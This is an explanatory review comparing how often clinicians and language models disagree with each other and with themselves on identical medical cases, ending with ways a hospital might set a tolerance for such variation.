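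Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 for thrombectomy and 0.57 for clot-dissolving drugs. Both are below 0.6, where "substantial" agreement begins on a commonly used scale. Ducroux and colleagues also asked the clinicians to score the visible brain damage on each scan, and the kappa for those scores was 0.33. Some of the disagreement about treatment may therefore come from different readings of the same scan.

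Clinicians can differ even when a guideline gives an answer. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), eight Portuguese doctors sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk. European guidelines give a formula and cut-offs for most such patients, and assign people with certain conditions directly to a category. Agreement among the doctors was 0.44 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.55) on Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Individual doctors' agreement with the consensus of three senior cardiologists ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. No doctor confused the lowest category with the highest.

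Groups of specialists disagree too. Certified cancer centres in Germany, Austria and Switzerland discuss each patient at a tumour board, a meeting of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists. Soff, Benz and colleagues asked these centres how they would treat several patients after surgery for bowel cancer, and 107 centres answered the questions on chemotherapy (*Heterogeneity of treatment preferences in the absence of guideline recommendations*, 2025). One patient was a 68-year-old whose tumour had grown through the outer surface of the bowel but had not reached the lymph nodes. The guideline says only that doctors should consider chemotherapy in such cases.

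| Choice | Share of centres |
|---|---|
| No chemotherapy | 33% |
| One type of drug | 28% |
| A combination that includes oxaliplatin | 39% |

Two centres picked at random would agree about 34% of the time (0.33² + 0.28² + 0.39²), which is almost the lowest possible with three options. The centres were less evenly split on some other open questions. For an 81-year-old with cancer in the lymph nodes, 80% chose a single type of drug. University hospitals, teaching hospitals and high-volume centres did not differ consistently from the others. Only about a third of the survey responses came from an actual board meeting. For the rest, a doctor answered for the board, so the figures may partly reflect individual opinion.

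### The same clinician asked twice

Evidence on how often doctors reverse their own decisions is scarcer, and the best-known examples are old. Rutkow and colleagues asked American surgeons in five specialties, including general surgery, gynaecology and urology, about the same cases on two occasions. Dlugos and colleagues summarize the results for 19 test cases:

| Answers that changed | Number of cases |
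|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 |
| 10–19% | 5 |
| 20–29% | 8 |
| 30–39% | 3 |
| Over 40% | 1 |

The average is about 23%, using the middle of each range and 45% for the last. On eight of the 19 cases, fewer than 70% of the surgeons agreed on what to do.

In Einhorn's 1974 study, which is also frequently cited, pathologists rated severity from biopsies. The textbook chapter *Noise* reports a correlation of 0.63 between their two ratings of the same biopsy. If the ratings were equally spread out both times, about 37% of their variance came from occasion noise. Like the intraclass correlation, this figure depends on how varied the cases are, so it can't be converted into the chance that a patient would get a different diagnosis. The chapter also reports a correlation of 0.7 for software programmers who estimated the work needed for the same project twice.

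In the more recent stroke thrombectomy study, 20 randomly chosen clinicians answered the cases again. Most had at least "substantial" agreement with their earlier answers, but on 7 of the 41 cases, five or more of the 20 reversed their decision.

Clinicians often reversed their own decisions in a later study of a less settled question. After doctors reopen a main brain artery, smaller clots sometimes remain further along, and the doctors must decide whether to treat those too. Boisseau, Benomar and colleagues (2024), in *The Management of Persistent Distal Occlusions after Mechanical Thrombectomy and Thrombolysis*, asked 31 clinicians about 60 such cases. Agreement between clinicians was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.12. When 29 of them answered again at least two months later, they switched between treating and waiting in 25.5% of the cases on average, and 23 of them switched in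 at least a fifth of the cases.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the noise was occasion noise. The votes split 60% for treating and 40% for waiting, so two unrelated votes would agree 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.12 raises this to about 58%, which means that two clinicians would disagree on about 42% of cases. If treating counts as 1 and waiting as 0, the squared noise is half the chance that two judgments disagree:

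system noise² ≈ 0.42 / 2 = 0.21

occasion noise² ≈ 0.255 / 2 = 0.13

By this estimate, occasion noise makes up about 60% of squared system noise. More than half of the apparent disagreement between experts would then come from individual experts answering the same case differently on different occasions. The estimate assumes that the clinicians didn't remember their first answers or change their general views before answering again.

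### A comparison from forensic science

A study of handwriting examiners measured consistency in more detail than most medical studies do. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) asked 86 examiners whether pairs of writing samples came from the same person. Examiners chose from five conclusions, ranging from "written by" the known writer, through "probably written by" and "no conclusion", to "not written by". The researchers assigned each examiner 100 comparisons over about ten months. Ten of these were undisclosed repeats of earlier ones, usually with dozens of other comparisons in between.

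| | Same examiner, two occasions | Two different examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same conclusion | 68% | 40.4% |
| Same or adjacent conclusion | 92% | 84.5% |
| Opposite definite conclusions | 1% | 1.2% |

Most changes affected how confident the examiner was, and complete reversals were rare. Still, only one of the 47 examiners who completed all ten repeats gave exactly the same answer every time. The reversal rates aren't directly comparable with those in the medical studies, which asked for a decision to treat or not, with no middle option. A change from "probably treat" to "probably wait" would count as a full reversal in those studies but not in this one.

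The researchers also knew who had written each sample, so they could check whether examiners repeated their mistakes. In the comparisons shown twice, examiners wrongly attributed a sample to the known writer 20 times on the first showing. They repeated 8 of these mistakes on the second showing, and 7 of those 8 involved samples written by twins. Asking an examiner again would therefore have exposed many of the errors, but it was less useful where the samples themselves were misleading.

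### Which differences are errors

The chapter *Noise* argues that two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right. That is true of the handwriting samples, because either one person wrote both samples in a pair or two people did. It is also true of most of the cardiovascular cases, where the guidelines specify a category. The three senior cardiologists initially agreed on 27 of the 30 patients, so the much wider variation among the eight doctors probably came mostly from mistakes in applying the guidelines.

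The argument is much weaker for treatment choices that research has not settled. Soff and colleagues say the differences between cancer centres reflect missing evidence rather than poor care. If two treatments are equally good as far as anyone knows, recommending either is defensible. Doctors may also weigh the benefits and side effects differently, and some patients would agree with each view. But the centre a patient happens to attend may determine their treatment, and Soff and colleagues expect that most patients don't know this.

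Some disagreement arises because doctors hold different beliefs about the facts. *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery* (Geurkink, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, 2023) described four patients with shoulder pain to Dutch orthopaedic surgeons and trainees. Between 4% and 25% would operate, depending on the patient. Those who would operate put the chance of benefit at 70% to 79%, compared with 15% to 29% among those who would not. The two groups differed much less in their estimates of harm.

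In trials, this operation has done no better than placebo surgery or non-surgical care, and an expert panel strongly recommends against it. A surgeon who expects the operation itself to help most patients is therefore probably wrong. But the survey question was about the chance of less pain, and some patients improve without surgery. A surgeon could give a high figure because patients usually feel better afterwards, even if the operation isn't the reason.

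Better information does not always bring doctors' estimates closer together. In a survey covered by Dlugos and colleagues, neurosurgeons estimated the chance that patients with severe head injuries would recover useful function within six months. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10% to 40% in the control group and from 10% to 50% among surgeons given an evidence-based prognosis.

New evidence might explain why one clinician later gives a different answer to the same case, but different values or training cannot easily do so. The doctor may also see little difference between the options. This fits the study by Boisseau and colleagues, in which clinicians were on average only 65% confident in their decisions. For about 70% of their answers, they were willing to enter the patient in a trial that would choose the treatment at random. If a doctor regards the options as equal, a reversal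 may do no harm on average, but the patient still deserves to know that the choice was close. If the evidence clearly favours one option, at least one of the answers was wrong.

### Control cases, grey-zone cases and kappa

Agreement studies usually include control cases, for which the right choice is well established. In the surgical study by Rutkow and colleagues, more than 95% of the surgeons agreed on eight of the nine control cases, and in the study of cancer centres, 98% of the centres followed a firm recommendation against chemotherapy for a small, early rectal tumour. Doctors who answered carelessly would have disagreed on these cases too, so the splits on other cases probably reflect real uncertainty.

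In a second control case in the cancer study, the guideline called for chemotherapy containing oxaliplatin, and 94% of the centres chose it. Of all the centres, 78% chose the version favoured by a trial published after the guideline's literature search, and 16% chose another version. Agreement was therefore 94% if the two versions count as the same answer, but 78% if they count as different answers.

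The mix of cases also affects the overall level of agreement. Suppose 95% of doctors make the expected choice on every control case and split evenly on every grey-zone case. The table shows the agreement researchers would find with different mixes of these cases.

| Patients in the study | Pairwise agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Half should clearly have treatment, half clearly should not | 90.5% | 0.81 |
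| A third of each, and a third in the grey zone | 77% | 0.54 |
| All in the grey zone | 50% | 0 |
| 2% should clearly have treatment, 98% clearly should not | 90.5% | 0.25 |

The doctors behave the same way in every row. Kappa is low in the last row because one answer dominates, as it did in the health-line example. Fahed and colleagues therefore advise against copying the proportions found in everyday practice when one option is rare.

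Both stroke studies aimed for the mix in the second row, but their kappas were 0.38 and 0.12. Boisseau and colleagues chose a third of their cases expecting most clinicians to treat, and another third expecting most to wait. Their very low kappa suggests that the clinicians were divided on many of those cases too.

### Vignettes and real practice

Clinicians may think less carefully about a vignette than about a real decision, because their answer doesn't affect a patient. The people who respond may also be unusual. Boisseau and colleagues invited 211 clinicians and 31 responded, while 39% of the cancer centres took part. An unusual sample would weaken estimates of how often doctors in general disagree more than it would weaken the evidence that experts can disagree.

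Vignettes also leave out much of what shapes a real decision. A doctor can normally examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague and find out what the patient wants. Some of these steps would resolve a disagreement, while others would add to it, since two doctors may ask different questions and get different histories. Doctors in real clinics also face fatigue and time pressure, which they may not experience when answering a survey at a convenient moment. Soff and colleagues therefore warn that vignettes may overstate or understate the differences in actual treatment.

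According to national records, about 7% of Dutch patients with the diagnosis had the shoulder operation in 2016. That falls within the survey's range of 4% to 25% of respondents who would operate, depending on which of the four invented patients they were considering. The comparison is loose because Geurkink and colleagues wrote those cases to bring out disagreement, and the survey took place five years later. The similarity also doesn't show that individual surgeons treat their own patients as they answered.

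Having a second person check the work can catch some errors before they have consequences. In the handwriting study, 88% of the examiners said their casework required a technical review or verification by someone else, which the test left out. When one examiner wrongly attributed a sample to the known writer, another examiner reached exactly the same conclusion only 7.9% of the time and chose "probably written by" another 11.7% of the time. An independent second examiner would therefore have questioned most of these mistakes, so the error rate is probably lower in reports that had such a check than among examiners working alone.

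## How much models differ on identical cases, compared with clinicians

Researchers have rerun language models on many of the kinds of decisions that doctors disagree on, including cancer treatment and operations on blood vessels in the brain. Some models gave the same recommendation on every rerun, while others changed it in a third of the cases or more.

### Treatment decisions

The transfusion case was one of four that Landon and colleagues gave to six models in March and April 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenEvidence, which was trained on biomedical literature. In the second case, the question was whether a woman with a treated bleeding ulcer should restart apixaban before going home. In the third, it was whether a man recovering from pneumonia could go home despite a blood test suggesting a slight decline in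 kidney function. In the fourth, it was whether a woman who had to pause apixaban for a procedure needed a temporary substitute (bridging).

The table gives the models' majority answers and, calculated from the published splits, how often two answers disagreed.

| Decision | Models in favour and against | Two runs of one model disagree | Runs of two different models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse today | 4 and 2 | 33% | 48% |
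| Restart apixaban | 3 and 3 | 33% | 54% |
| Discharge today | 3 and 3 | 13% | 58% |
| Bridge | 1 and 5 | 20% | 30% |
| Average | | 25% | 47% |

On the discharge question, each model mostly gave the same answer across runs, but the models disagreed with each other. Part of the disagreement arose because Gemini repeatedly misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence never changed its recommendation across the five runs of a case and wrote short, confident directives, while Grok 3 wrote the longest answers and was the least consistent. No model's answer explicitly mentioned that the choice was uncertain. The researchers counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so some of the changes in recommendation were probably between two weak preferences.

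Landon and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* used a less selective sample, the 107 eligible patients with pancreatic or bile duct cancer whom a South Korean hospital's tumour board discussed in one year. Each model was run four times per patient through its public website, between November 2025 and May 2026, to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, monitoring and further tests. Two runs of the same model disagreed on 32% of patients for GPT-4o, about 26% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing later runs with the first gives a similar range, 12.8% to 30.2%.

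This instability also affected how well the models appeared to match the board. Claude agreed with the board on 48.6% of patients in its first run, the lowest of the four models, but averaged 59.3% over four runs. GPT-4o had the highest agreement in the first run, at 72.9%, but averaged 64.3%. A study that used only the first run would have exaggerated the gap between them about fivefold. Even high agreement would have been weak evidence of a model's skill, because the board chose chemotherapy for 72% of the patients. A program that always recommended chemotherapy would have matched the board about as often as the best model did, with perfect repeatability.

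Giving a model the guidelines did not remove the variation. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, supplied GPT-5.4 Thinking with German, European and American guideline documents. In three sessions on different days, they asked it what treatment 30 German patients should have after surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. The model was fully consistent across the sessions for 61 of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline set (68%).

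The model was more consistent on pancreatic cancer than on bowel cancer. Guidelines recommend chemotherapy for most patients who have had surgery for pancreatic cancer that has not spread. For bowel cancer, the decision depends on several features of the tumour, and the guidelines sometimes accept either chemotherapy or monitoring, so two runs can give different advice and both follow the guidelines.

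The most consistent treatment recommendations came from a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that may rupture. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, described 67 patients from an Australian hospital to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models could recommend observation, filling the aneurysm with coils through a catheter, or closing it with a clip in open surgery. Each model's agreement with itself over five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.84 and 0.86, which counts as "almost perfect" on a common scale. Each model still changed its recommendation in at least one run for 16% to 19% of the patients.

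The models also differed from one another, though less than the study's emphasis on "inter-model variability" suggests. By majority answer, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on whether to treat in 92.5% of cases, Claude and ChatGPT in 85.1%, and Claude and Gemini in 83.6%. All three agreed on 54 of the 67 patients. In 7 of the other 13 cases, Claude favoured observation while the other two favoured treatment.

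### Ethical dilemmas

Consistency was even higher on short yes-or-no questions about medical ethics. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 dilemmas about clinical practice, technology, research and public health, each describing a proposed action. They asked five models whether to approve each action, running each model three times per dilemma at temperature 0.

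| Model | Dilemmas with three identical answers | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 44% |

Claude's figure leaves out one dilemma that Claude refused to answer in all three runs. Llama, a small model from 2024, rejected most of the proposals, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it reliably told them apart.

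The answer format may explain some of the pattern. The instructions required models to answer yes or no before explaining, so a model that does not reason beforehand gives its decision in the first word. At temperature 0, that word will rarely change between runs. The three models that varied, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, are all designed to reason before they answer, which gives two runs more places to diverge. The study did not test this explanation.

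On average, two models agreed on 79% of the dilemmas. All five models answered 59 of the dilemmas, and at least one dissented on 27 of those. Llama was the only dissenter on 13 of the 27, so the other four models disagreed among themselves on 14. The descriptions had a median length of 18 words, far less detail than an ethics committee would normally have, and the study did not define correct answers.

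### Medication reviews and automated judges

Some advice is open-ended. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to review the records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model listed problems with each patient's medicines and proposed changes. A clinician checked one review per patient, and the researchers then ran the model ten times per patient. A second language model scored the reviews from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings.

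The standard deviation of a patient's scores averaged 0.192, and the gap between a patient's best and worst review averaged 0.55. Only 14% of patients had a standard deviation below 0.1. The judge's own scores had an average standard deviation of 0.041. Comparing the squares of 0.041 and 0.192 suggests that judging produced about 5% of the variance.

These scores measure the quality of a review, not whether the advice changed. Two reviews with different mistakes can get the same score, and a review can lose points for a minor omission. A more direct measure of change is whether the model recommended any intervention at all. When it recommended one on the first run, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but when it first found nothing to change, another run agreed only 62.9% of the time. Overall, two runs disagreed for roughly 11% of patients.

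A clean review was therefore much less dependable than a warning. The mix of patients probably contributed, because the researchers deliberately included many people with known prescribing risks, and the clinician found a problem in 74% of the sample. Warnings were the usual result, so a clean review was more likely to be the exception among a patient's ten runs.

Automated judges can be less reliable when they give pass-or-fail verdicts and few answers pass. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated online consultations. One model plays the patient, and another plays the doctor, who asks questions, arranges tests and referrals, and writes a clinical note. Other models judge the clinical decisions, the conversation and the use of the software, and a consultation passes only if it passes on all three.

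The researchers had the same recorded consultations judged three times, for four models in the doctor's role. Between 90.2% and 94.0% of consultations got the same overall verdict every time. Most consultations fail clearly, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

Gemini 4 Argon's consultations passed 19.7% of the time on average, and 9.8% of them did not get the same verdict in all three judgings. When one of three verdicts differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so any two judgings disagreed on about 6.5% of consultations. Half of these disagreements, or 3.3% of all consultations, were a pass followed by a fail, so about one pass in six would become a fail on a second judging. For Qwen3.8-Max, which passed only 6.4% of the time, the same calculation gives nearly one in three. Anyone who reruns a model and compares the verdicts will find some changes that come entirely from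 the judge.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Zhu and colleagues also repeated whole consultations with three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran each model through the text-only cases three times, and did this at two levels of reasoning effort for two of the models. They call the results generally stable because the pass rates barely changed.

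We would expect stable pass rates even if the results for individual patients were completely unstable. If every consultation passed or failed by an independent random draw with a 21% chance of passing, the pass rate over 540 cases would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points, because the lucky and unlucky draws would nearly cancel out. The last column of the table gives this standard deviation for each model.

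| Model and reasoning effort | Average overall pass rate | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if every result were a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 21.1% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 20.4% | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 17.5% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 21.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 9.7% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Two of the five observed standard deviations equal the value expected from pure chance. The other three are lower, which would happen if many patients got the same result each time, but a standard deviation from three trials is very imprecise. We can't tell from these data how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would give the same patient different advice. Even case-by-case results would not measure sampling variability alone, because the simulated patient's replies can also vary, and a doctor model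 that asks a different question gets a different history.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies report consistency in several ways. The table converts their results to the chance that two runs on the same case disagree.

| Decisions | Models | Runs per case | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospital decisions | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenEvidence | 5 | 0–55% |
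| Pancreatic and bile duct cancer | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 13–32% |
| Treatment after cancer surgery | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3 | 21–32% |
| Brain aneurysms | Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 7–16% |
| Medication reviews (any intervention or none) | gpt-oss-120b | 10 | About 11% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama-3-8B, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0–10% |

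Most of the ranges go from the steadiest model to the least steady. The range for treatment after cancer surgery instead reflects uncertainty about how the runs split, because that study reports only how often all three runs agreed. The remaining cases could have split two to one or three ways. The aneurysm range reflects both this uncertainty and differences between models.

The number of possible answers is one likely reason for the differences. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for disagreement than a choice of five treatments. Krollmann and colleagues also considered details such as drug type and treatment sequence when judging whether a recommendation followed the guidelines. The same effect appeared with the clinical agents that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, whose orders could differ in many small ways.

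Several models appear in more than one study, which allows comparison of the same model on different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never changed its answer on the ethical dilemmas, but two of its runs disagreed on 26% of the Korean cancer patients. Gemini 3 Pro had a kappa of 0.74 on those patients and 0.86 on the aneurysms. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's consistency on one task will carry over to another. The studies differed in several ways, including the temperature, the length of the case descriptions and the number of options, so their results don't show which difference mattered most.

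Variation also depends on how difficult the case is, but a model's answers don't necessarily vary on the cases that doctors find hard. Bowel cancer, where some treatments are optional, produced more variation than pancreatic cancer. A model can give two recommendations almost equally often on a case that doctors find easy, and strongly favor one recommendation on a case that divides doctors evenly.

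Temperature doesn't seem to explain all of the variation. The ethics study used temperature 0 and found little variation, but DeepSeek-R1 still changed its answer on 15% of the dilemmas. Most of the treatment studies used public websites, which don't show the temperature, so its effect on their results is unknown.

Newer models have not been consistently steadier. On the same Korean patients, GPT-5.2 gave conflicting answers less often than GPT-4o (26% versus 32%). But GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is newer than both, changed its advice on about a third of the combinations in the German cancer study. Llama-3-8B, the oldest model in the ethics study, never changed its answer.

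### Which human comparison is fair

Reruns of a model are most like one clinician's repeated answers. The table adds the human counterparts of other kinds of variation.

| Question | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| How stable is one adviser? | Reruns of one model | One clinician who answers the same case twice |
| How much does the choice of adviser matter? | Answers from different models | Answers from different clinicians |
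| How much does the description matter? | One model, case described differently | One clinician, case described differently |

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares physicians and models on the same triage cases and then on altered versions of them. Most other comparisons set reruns of one model against a whole panel of doctors. This makes the model look more consistent by comparison, because the panel's disagreement includes lasting differences between doctors, which reruns of a single model can't have.

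In the study of small clots left after stroke treatment, two different clinicians disagreed on about 42% of cases, while individual clinicians reversed their own decisions on 25.5%. If a model's runs disagreed on 30% of the same cases, the model would be more consistent than two different clinicians are with each other, but less consistent than a typical clinician is with their own earlier decisions.

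Landon and colleagues' models vary much as those clinicians do. Two runs of the same model disagreed 25% of the time, and runs of different models disagreed 47% of the time. By the method used for the clot study, differences between runs make up about half of the models' squared system noise. The equivalent share for the clinicians is about 60%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different cases and four cases is a very small sample.

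In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the hospital study's researchers wrote that disagreement between models was unsurprising because six clinicians would probably disagree too. They were more surprised that the models disagreed with themselves. That reaction is less convincing given that clinicians also disagree with themselves, and did so at a similar rate in the clot study.

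Comparing a model with a panel of doctors is still useful for judging how consistency would change if a hospital replaced many doctors' judgment with one model's. Similar patients would no longer get different advice just because they saw different doctors, so only the model's run-to-run variation would remain. A model with 30% disagreement would therefore be more consistent than a panel with 42%, although every patient would also be exposed to the same model's biases.

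For a fair comparison, models and clinicians also need to give the same number of answers per case and have the same options and information. In the aneurysm study, all three models recommended treating ten patients whom the hospital's specialists had decided to observe. Narayan and colleagues found that in each case the specialists knew something the written description left out, so the models' agreement with each other was no sign that they were right. One patient had progressive dementia, for example, and another had suffered a stroke during an earlier procedure.

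### Doctors and models on the same cases

The most informative study of this kind, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), examines decisions that depend on values. It introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different principles, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. One example is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Two physicians had to approve every case, and they rejected more than half of the candidates.

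Twenty-five physicians, mostly recruited as a US-based panel, chose an option for each dilemma once. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1.0. The models wrote free text, and another model extracted the decision from each answer. A human reviewer checked 50 answers and agreed with the extracted decision on all of them.

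The physicians were deeply divided, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24. On 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The median entropy of their answers was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18 to 7 split. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero, so each gave the same answer in all ten runs on at least half of the dilemmas. A typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the dilemmas.

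The physicians' entropy measures disagreement among 25 people who each answered once, while a model's entropy measures variation across reruns of one system, so this contrast does not show that a model is more consistent than a doctor. A physician who answered the same dilemma ten times might also have chosen the same option every time. The models also differed from one another. On the psychiatric case, for example, both the physicians and the models were sharply divided.

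Chandak and colleagues found that the variation in a model's answers across reruns does not reflect the range of opinion among doctors. The correlation between a model's entropy on a case and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 across the models, with a range of −0.18 to 0.29. A person who asks a model the same question several times would therefore learn almost nothing about whether experts disagree.

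The VALUEPRISM result conflicts with Landon and colleagues' suggestion that models reflect the ambiguity of such cases much as clinicians do. It is stronger evidence because it covers many more cases and newer models, and compares the models with real doctors' answers. But most of the models' entropies were zero, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation. The dilemmas also state what the patient wants and rule out a third option, which may have led to firmer answers than the brief hospital cases did.

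*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, with 137 American primary care physicians surveyed in 2017. The physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening and diet advice with two patients, in either a long or a short visit. Each model answered the same survey in the role of 137 invented physicians, who varied in age, specialty and experience.

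| Patient and visit | Median standard deviation, models | Median standard deviation, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, long visit | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| First patient, short visit | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Second patient, long visit | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Second patient, short visit | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The description of the physician changed each time, so the models' spread combines sampling variability with any effect of those descriptions. Reruns with one fixed description would probably vary even less. The physicians' spread again comes from differences between people, so the results show that one model answering as 137 different physicians varies less than 137 real physicians do.

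The invented physicians also failed to reproduce some real differences of opinion. In the short visits, 38% of the real physicians were likely to discuss diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of the invented ones. Time pressure made ratings more varied in both groups.

An older and smaller study, *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source* (Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues, 2025), tested ChatGPT 3.5 and six surgeons at a Berlin hospital on 40 invented patients who had dislocated a shoulder for the first time. The model and the surgeons chose between five treatments for each patient. The model gave the same answer in two sessions for 70% of the patients. The three trainee surgeons all agreed on 35%, and the three specialists on 32.5%. The model was compared with itself and the surgeons with one another, so these figures don't show that the model is twice as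 consistent as surgeons.

The study compares two answers from the model with answers from three surgeons, and three people are less likely to be unanimous than two. When the three surgeons were not unanimous, either two of them agreed or all three differed, so two trainees picked at random would have agreed on between 35% and 57% of the patients, and two specialists on between 32.5% and 55%. The model's 70% agreement is still higher, but by a smaller margin, and this still compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of different people. The study can't show whether a surgeon who saw the 40 cases again would have matched their earlier answers more or less than 70% of the time.

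None of these three studies tested any doctor twice on the same question, so the closest comparison combines results from different studies. Clinicians changed 25.5% of their answers in the clot study, and American surgeons changed about 23% in an older study. In the Korean cancer study, GPT-4o was less consistent than these doctors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about as consistent, and Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent. The three models in the aneurysm study were also more consistent than the doctors.

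These comparisons can err in either direction. The Korean study offered five options instead of two, which makes disagreement more likely, but it also included many patients for whom the choice was fairly clear, which makes disagreement less likely. Clinicians may also remember a case and repeat their earlier answer, while a model in a new session has no record of the previous run.

The clot study already provides the human data for a direct comparison, since 29 clinicians answered its 60 cases twice. Running a model five times on each case would take only 300 answers.

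## Setting a tolerance

Suppose a hospital ran that test, and two runs of the model disagreed on 17% of the cases on average. To judge the result, the hospital needs a tolerance, which is a limit, fixed before testing, on the variation it will accept for a stated use. It could base the tolerance on how consistent clinicians are, on the rules that laboratories and factories apply to measuring instruments, or on the harm a flip can do. These approaches can give very different limits for the same system.

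### As steady as a clinician

The simplest human standard is that a model should change its recommendation no more often than a clinician who sees the same case again. In the clot study, clinicians reversed 25.5% of their decisions, so by this standard two runs of a model should disagree on no more than that share of cases.

The hospital also has to allow for chance in its sample. Suppose the five runs are unanimous on 40 of the 60 cases, split four to one on 10 and split three to two on 10. The average disagreement between two runs is 16.7%. With each case as the sampling unit, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 22%, so the model meets the 25.5% tolerance. If only 36 cases were unanimous and 12 split each way, the average would be 20% and the upper confidence limit 25.4%, which barely passes. To pass with a sample of this size, the measured average therefore can't be much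 above 20%. This calculation treats the clinicians' figure as exact, although it is an estimate from 29 people.

The main weakness of this rule is that it ignores what the model recommends. A program that told every patient to wait would pass, because its answers would never disagree with one another. A second human standard addresses this by requiring that a model disagree with clinicians no more than they disagree with one another.

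### The interchangeability test

Radiologists have a formal version of the second standard, which they use when they want to replace one type of scan with another and cannot find out what was really wrong with each patient. As *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) explains, researchers compare how often two readers agree when both use the existing scan with how often they agree when one uses the new scan. The scans are interchangeable if the disagreements in the two cases are similar in frequency and type.

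Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, applied the test to a shorter MRI examination of the spine. They subtracted the second agreement rate from the first to get the individual equivalence index, and calculated its confidence interval by resampling the patients 1,000 times. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used a version of the index to compare an AI program with expert readers of children's X-rays.

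For an advice system, the clinicians take the place of the standard scan and a single run of the model takes the place of the new one. If a share q of clinicians would treat a patient and the model recommends treatment with probability p, then:

agreement between two clinicians = q² + (1 − q)²

agreement between the model and a clinician = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| | 70% of clinicians would treat | 50% of clinicians would treat |
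|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians agree | 58% | 50% |
| Model that always recommends treatment | 70% | 50% |
| Model that recommends it in 70% of runs | 58% | 50% |
| Model that recommends it in 50% of runs | 50% | 50% |
| Model that never recommends it | 30% | 50% |

On the first patient, a model that picks its answer by coin toss agrees with clinicians 8 percentage points less often than they agree with one another, so it would fail a test with a 5-point margin. The second patient divides clinicians evenly, so every model gets the same result, however often its answer changes. The interchangeability test therefore can't limit sampling variability on evenly divided cases, and the hospital still needs the first standard for those.

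The margin is a matter of judgment. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* compared two X-ray views of children's hips, using a margin of 3 degrees that the researchers chose by consensus. Omoumi and Obuchowski insist only that researchers define agreement and the largest acceptable difference in advance, and test enough patients to detect a difference of that size.

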